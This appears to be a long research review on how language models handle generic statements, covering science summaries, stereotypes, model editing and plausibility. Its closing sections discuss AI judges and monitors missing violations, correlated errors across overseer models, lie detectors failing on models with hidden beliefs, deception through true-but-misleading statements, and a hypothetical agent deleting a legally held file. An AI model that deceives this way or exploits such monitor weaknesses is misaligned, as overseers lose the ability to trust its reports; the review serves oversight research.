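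The results for tense are more worrying. Across all groups, putting a finding in the past tense lowered ratings of how widely it applied by 0.36 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests a drop of about 0.2 points for laypeople and almost no change for either model. If the models barely distinguish "reduced" from "reduce", their summaries might well replace one with the other.

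Finally, people and models in the survey chose the wording that would best report a statistically significant result. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent of the people who made a choice. DeepSeek chose it only 4 percent of the time, even though its ratings of how widely generics apply were higher than ChatGPT-5's. A model's ratings are therefore a poor guide to how often it will recommend generics.

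### Generics about social groups

Generics about people can also spread stereotypes. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes experiments by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues with sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". People accepted these generics on little evidence, but then took them to apply to nearly all of the animals. A stereotype can grow in the same way, from a few cases into a belief about almost everyone in a group.

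Generics can also encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a group are fundamentally alike. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, cite psychological research in which generic language passed essentialist beliefs between people and even across generations. In that research, people heard generics from other people. Chatbot text may have the same effect, but the studies of model output described here measured only the text, not its effect on readers' beliefs.

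Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, scored argumentative essays by how generic their clauses were and found that models' essays were more generic than people's. They suggest that this may make the models' arguments look like neutral information. Their score covers generics of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many were about social groups.

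*Not What, But How* (2026) describes a more specific check. A language model looks for three things in a sentence: a term for a group, one of several grammatical forms (including the bare plural, as in "birds fly") and a lasting trait attributed to the group. This would catch "Scots are drunkards" and ignore "three Scots were drunk". But the check gives one label to a whole response, so a response with one stereotype counts the same as a response with ten. The paper also defines a generalization as a claim about all members of a group, which fits universals but not generics.

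Stereotypes in generic form are hard to refute because generics allow exceptions. A sober Scot disproves "all Scots are drunkards" but not "Scots are drunkards", since people can treat him as a special case. Allaway and colleagues asked online workers to act as moderators and choose the best of several computer-generated replies to a stereotype. The workers most often chose replies that widened the claim, such as "Lots of people can be drunkards", and least often chose those that named exceptions. Many of the exceptions were wrong. For example, one reply listed Michael Jackson as an Ethiopian. But leaving out the replies that workers had marked as incorrect didn't change the ranking.

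Exceptions did somewhat better when researchers wrote the replies themselves. In *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023) compared six types of reply. Counterexamples came third, behind replies that mentioned other qualities of the group and replies that pointed out how much people vary. General disapproval was least often the first choice, but GPT-4 and the smaller model Alpaca mostly wrote replies of this type when asked to respond to hateful posts. People more often used counterexamples and other specific arguments.

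Both studies measured which replies people preferred, not whether a reply changed anyone's mind. On this evidence, adding "but not all of them" to a stereotype makes it more accurate but does little to counter it. An accurate figure and a comparison with other groups would probably counter it better, since they challenge the idea that the trait sets the group apart.

### When a generic is the right sentence

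Scientists often write generics, and a textbook that replaced "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with a list of trials would be hard to read. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics are an essential part of scientific knowledge when the evidence supports them, and that they make research easier to understand. Patients also want to know what a result means for them now, and they can't learn that from a sentence about past participants. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a reply to their study, that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose.

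This is a good reason not to treat every generic as an error. But someone who asks for a summary of one trial wants to know what that trial found. If the summary gives only the generic, the reader can't tell whether it is based on 300 patients or on decades of research. A model that has information about other trials can mention them separately.

Copying a paper's wording isn't always enough, either. The same researchers report in Stuff (2025) that more than half of over 500 studies in leading medical journals generalized beyond the people studied, and fewer than 10 percent of these broad claims came with a justification.

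### Checking a summary

A reader with access to the paper can check a summary in three steps.

1. Mark every claim about the results that has no quantifier, is in the present tense or recommends something. Include claims with "may" or "suggests", because these words express doubt without saying who was in the study.
2. Find the result behind each claim, in the results section if possible, since the abstract may already be too broad. Note who took part, what the researchers compared, how large the effect was and how long they followed it.
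3. Put back whatever the summary left out. If the broader claim is well supported by other research, keep it as a separate sentence and cite that research.

For example, another of Llama 3.3's summaries in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing blood clots after hip or knee replacement. There is no quantifier, and the claim is in the present tense. The original conclusion was about patients who had these operations for osteoarthritis, and about clots that caused symptoms within 90 days. A corrected version would be:

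"Among patients who had a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, symptomatic blood clots within 90 days were more common with aspirin than with enoxaparin."

This still doesn't give the size of the difference, so the reader should add the percentage of patients in each group who had clots. Changing only the tense would have helped much less, because laypeople in the 2026 survey still thought past-tense findings applied quite widely.

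A model can help with the second step if the prompt asks it to list the participants, the comparison, the effect and the duration, with the passage that supports each. This prompt is more specific than a request for accuracy, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one like it, so the reader should still compare the list with the paper.

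## Judging what the errors mean for world knowledge and oversight

Testers can't check what a model has learned about penguins against a source, as they could check a summary against the original paper. They have only the model's answers and internal states, and the answer "penguins fly" has at least four possible explanations. The model may lack the fact that penguins are flightless, or have it and fail to use it. It may have learned only that "penguin", "bird" and "fly" are associated, without anything that works like a category. Or the test itself may have caused the error.

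### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different things about how the model will behave when the tester changes the question.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The fact is missing | The model is wrong in every format, but right once the prompt states the fact |
| The fact is present but unused | The model is right when the question is more direct, or its internal states separate statements that its answers confuse |
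| There is an association without structure | The property goes to the nearest name, or spreads to similar things of another kind |
| The test is at fault | Irrelevant wording changes the answer, the answer key is doubtful, or people make the same error |

New evidence can move an error from one row to another. Models that assigned hooves to the nearest invented name seemed to lack any structure, but many of them improved once the prompt included solved examples, so the original test was partly responsible for the errors.

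Association and structure are also less distinct than they look, because associations can produce categories. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on their invented family tree, then grouped the eight names by how similar the models' internal representations of them were. In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the groups reproduced the whole tree. They had not done so before training, and no sentence in the training text stated which names belonged together. When the researchers stopped including sentences about the names in the training text, the models gradually stopped generalizing along the tree.

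The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein reject the general claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do. Even if they are right, a particular error about penguins could still come from a shortcut.

### What a failure shows about ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a creature or system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they do expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity.

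The distinction can also help confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed to learn it even when he didn't have to speak, it's more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in their ability to learn grammar.

When comparing people and machines, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or adapting the task to each. In one of his examples, image classifiers that could choose only from a fixed list of labels called a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

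Tests of generics have the same problem. Volunteers asked whether Quacky the duck lays eggs could say they couldn't tell, while many tests of models allow only "yes" or "no". A fair comparison would give people and models the same options and instructions.

Some differences between people and models remain when the two are tested under matched conditions. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and they had the same two answers to choose from as the networks. Among the tests of exceptions, the one with pictures of altered animals comes closest to showing such a difference, because people did far better than models on the same pictures.

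The same care should apply to human errors. Many people accept "all ducks lay eggs", and volunteers rated a duck as more likely to lay eggs than to be female. If a model gave these answers, critics might well say it had no idea what a duck is, but nobody says this about the volunteers. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human ability.

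This doesn't excuse every model error. Psychologists tested their excuses for the volunteers' errors by changing the duck test, and anyone who blames a test for a model's error should likewise change the test and see whether the error goes away. An error that people also make can still do harm if the model is supposed to catch it.

### Changing a fact inside the model

Model editing means changing particular facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It is a good test of structure because, in a model with real categories, changing one fact should change others.

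In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 edits that moved something into a new category. If a cobra becomes a kind of dog, for example, it should bark, although the edit never mentions barking. They tried three methods on Llama-2 7B: further training, ROME (which rewrites a small part of the model's weights), and a prompt that first asked the model to imagine the change. Nineteen people were given the same instruction and answered the same kind of questions. Guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time.

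| | Before editing | Further training | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Right about properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Right about properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Accuracy on the properties that should stay the same is weak evidence of inheritance, since the model scored 78 percent on them before any editing. The 47 percent score with prompting is more informative, because prompting doesn't change the weights and so a faulty edit can't explain the errors. The wrong options included the thing's old properties, and the model may have kept choosing these because it learned them in training. But Llama-2 7B is a small model from 2023, and newer ones may do much better when the prompt states the change.

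*TAXI* moves a member to another kind, whereas changing "birds fly" would alter a fact about the kind itself. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models (2024)* comes closer to the second case. It changes the definition of a concept, such as "publisher", and tests what happens to the concept's instances. When *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing (2024)* ran such edits, the models mostly still classified the old instances under the concept. The paper considers this unreasonable, but whether it is depends on what the edit means. If we learn that publishers make shoes, we could conclude either that a familiar publishing house isn't a publisher or that it makes shoes.

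*KnowledgeSmith (2025)* edited facts at different levels of a hierarchy. Changes at the top spread downwards more strongly than corrections at the bottom spread upwards, and facts at the bottom were usually the easiest to change. In biology, for example, one editing method with 1,000 training examples reached 46 percent accuracy at the bottom and 39 percent at the top. Inheritance requires changes to spread downwards. Weak upward spread may be desirable, because learning that penguins swim shouldn't change what a model answers about birds in general.

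Newer editing methods still often fail to update the logical consequences of an edited fact. In 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, the method in *SUIT (2025)* always carried the change over to other names for the same subject. It updated logical consequences only 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the best competing method.

None of these studies checks whether exceptions stay the same when a general claim is edited. A tester could check this by editing a model to include the claim that birds get around by rolling, then asking it three questions.

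| Question | Right answer | What "by rolling" or its absence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A wug is a bird. How does it get around? | By rolling | Any other answer suggests that members don't inherit the change |
| How do penguins get around? | By walking and swimming | "By rolling" suggests that the change has overridden an exception |
| How do bats get around? | By flying | "By rolling" suggests that the change has spread to things that resemble birds |

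The wug is there because a model probably has separate information about how robins move, which could override the edit, just as its information about penguins should. It would also help to look inside the model after the edit. Rodriguez and colleagues found a part of the internal state that affects inheritance, and they suggest measuring how editing changes that part.

### Separating unlikely events from impossible ones

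A study led by researchers at Brown University, which they presented in April 2026, looks for world knowledge without changing the model. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models internally separate four types of event:

- probable: someone cools a drink with ice
- improbable: someone cools a drink with snow
- impossible: someone cools a drink with fire
- inconceivable: someone cools a drink with yesterday.

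They took pairs of sentences like these and recorded the hidden state h at the full stop. For probable and impossible events, they then calculated a direction v:

v = average of (h of the probable sentence − h of the impossible sentence)

They classified each new pair by projecting both hidden states onto v and labelling the sentence with the higher value as the probable one. They found a separate direction for each pair of categories, using sentences from *Shades of Zero (2025)*. Volunteers in that study rated impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, both near zero, but could still tell them apart, so likelihood alone can't explain the distinction.

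The researchers then tested the directions on other sets of sentences. One included biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. Another paired "the scientific research was funded by the microscope" with the same sentence about a traveler. "Microscope" is more closely associated with scientific research, but only the traveler could fund it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability at separating every pair of categories, and they kept this advantage on the misleading pairs. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* reports that they were about 85 percent accurate even at distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

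The directions also reflect people's doubts. For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts how many people would call an event possible, each time leaving the predicted event out of the fit. Here are some of their examples.

| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who called it possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
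| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Lepori calls the result evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The study is good evidence that models have more information about plausibility than their sentence probabilities show. The claim about causes goes further, since a model could sort events much as people do without representing why fire doesn't cool a drink. The evidence that these directions affect what models write is also preliminary.

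The study is about events, so it would have to be extended to cover generics. A tester could compare "the penguin flew over the fence" with "the robin flew over the fence". If a model answers that penguins fly, but its hidden state for the penguin sentence falls on the impossible side, it probably encodes the fact that penguins don't fly but doesn't use it when answering. Sentences in which the two birds swim across a bay would provide a control, because the penguin sentence should then be the more plausible one.

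### A rule with an exception

The cause of an error matters in oversight, which here means using models' reports and judgements to check AI systems. Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy its servers under this rule: "Agents may delete temporary files, except those under a legal hold." A legal hold is an order to keep records that a court may need. The agent deletes two temporary files, A and B, and the log shows that B was under a legal hold. Another model then judges from the rule and the log whether the agent complied.

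The right verdict is that the agent didn't follow the rule. A judge that passes the agent because temporary files may be deleted makes the same mistake as a model that reads that Tweety is a penguin and still concludes that Tweety flies. Asking the judge a few more questions, each in a separate prompt with the same rule and log, would help to find the cause.

| Question to the judge | What a wrong answer suggests |
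|---|---|
| Which file was under a legal hold? | It missed the hold or attached it to file A |
| May agents delete a temporary file under a legal hold? | It misread the rule |

If the judge answers both correctly and still passes the agent, it had the information and didn't use it. The tester should also list the files in the opposite order, in case the judge picks the first or last one. The original question may also be at fault, because the word "generally" in "Did the agent generally follow the rule?" could lead a judge to overlook one file.

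The right answer also depends on how the rules are worded. If the company had written "agents may delete temporary files" and "agents may not delete files under a legal hold" as separate rules, neither kind of file would be a subkind of the other. File B would belong to both kinds, as Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and a judge could reasonably reply that the rules conflict. Whoever writes the rules should state which one takes priority.

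Overall accuracy can be high even when a judge makes this type of error every time. If 20 of 1,000 deleted files were under a legal hold, a judge that ignores holds is right about the other 980 and scores 98 percent, but misses every violation. Testers should report accuracy on the exceptions separately, and include files with irrelevant labels to catch a judge that flags anything unusual.

No study described here tests a judge on a rule like this, so extending the results about birds to legal holds is an inference. In the closest test, by Sadhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made almost no errors when a subkind overrode a kind, so a good current model may well handle one short, explicit rule. Long policies and logs with many files would be harder, because the judge also has to track which label belongs to which file. The evidence that models drop limits from research summaries is more directly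 relevant to oversight, since people may read a model's summary of a safety test instead of the full results.

### Whether a second model would notice

A company might ask another model to check the judge, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same ones. Across 71 models answering one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

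Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading other models by whether their answers matched its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as correct. The method may overstate the problem, since a judge given a full explanation might detect some of these errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This is partly because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble good judges, but the link remained after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67 percent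 of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent to 41 percent).

Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that these findings are correlational and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

With a yes-or-no question such as "Can kakapos fly?", two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. What matters then is whether they are wrong about the same birds. For such questions, the measure that Goel and colleagues use can take this simple form:

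k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 exceptions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Now suppose both are wrong on the same 15 exceptions, and each is wrong alone on 5 more. They agree on 90 of the 100, and k is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. The second model catches only 5 of the first one's 20 errors, compared with 16 if their errors were unrelated.

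I̶t̶ seems likely that typicality errors, in which a model gives the typical property to an exception, are shared more often than most.

Models learn from much of the same text, so they have the same reason to expect birds to fly and may miss the same exceptions. In the study of medical images, for instance, nearly all the wrong answers about a single fused kidney were "two". But nobody seems to have measured how much these errors overlap across models, so this too is an inference.

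A company can give both models the same set of exceptions and count how many of the first model's errors the second one catches. It could also ask the second model a different question, such as "Was either file under a legal hold?" instead of "Did the agent comply?" Asking about the hold points the model to the exception, so it is less likely to answer based on the usual case.

Shared errors also matter in training. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to those of the smaller models.

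### Looking for truth inside the model

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on a model's answers by using truth probes, small classifiers that take the model's hidden state and predict whether the statement it has just processed is true. If a probe worked on "penguins fly", it could help to show whether a model that gets this wrong lacks the fact that penguins can't fly or has it but doesn't use it.

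Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other subjects classified 81 to 83 percent of plain scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the plain versions of the same facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60 percent.

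They also tested a method that needs no labels. It gives a probe pairs such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat", and trains it to produce two probabilities, p and q, that add up to one and aren't both near one half. The probe minimizes

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

A probe can do this without detecting truth. If it gives every plain sentence 0.97 and every negated one 0.03, the result is 0 + 0.0009, which is almost perfect. But the probe is wrong about every pair in which the negated sentence is true. The probes in the study mostly learned to detect "not", and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent.

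Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe trained on uncontroversial facts may learn to detect what people commonly believe instead of what is true, because the two coincide in its training data. "All ducks lay eggs" would help to separate them, since it is false but many people accept it. Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use. They compare this to an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone can make good predictions by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions.

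Later results on negation are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth (2025)* questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that success depends more on the model than on the probe. However, it counts any result better than chance as success, which is a lenient standard. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found the failure in early layers but not in the middle ones. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier result, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model. The studies also used different models and probes, and either could be responsible.

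The same 2026 study also found that its probes worked well for recalled facts but much less well when the model had to count, as in "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A judge that has to combine a rule, an exception and a log may have similar difficulty, though the study didn't test this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose probes with more than two categories, which might suit generics whose truth is disputed.

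Lie detectors have problems too. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on internal states or probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82 percent, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

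Even a perfect truth probe would miss some misleading generics. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive without stating anything false. For example, if someone asks whether an agent ever deletes protected files, a model could reply "the agent deletes temporary files", which is true as a generic but leaves out file B.
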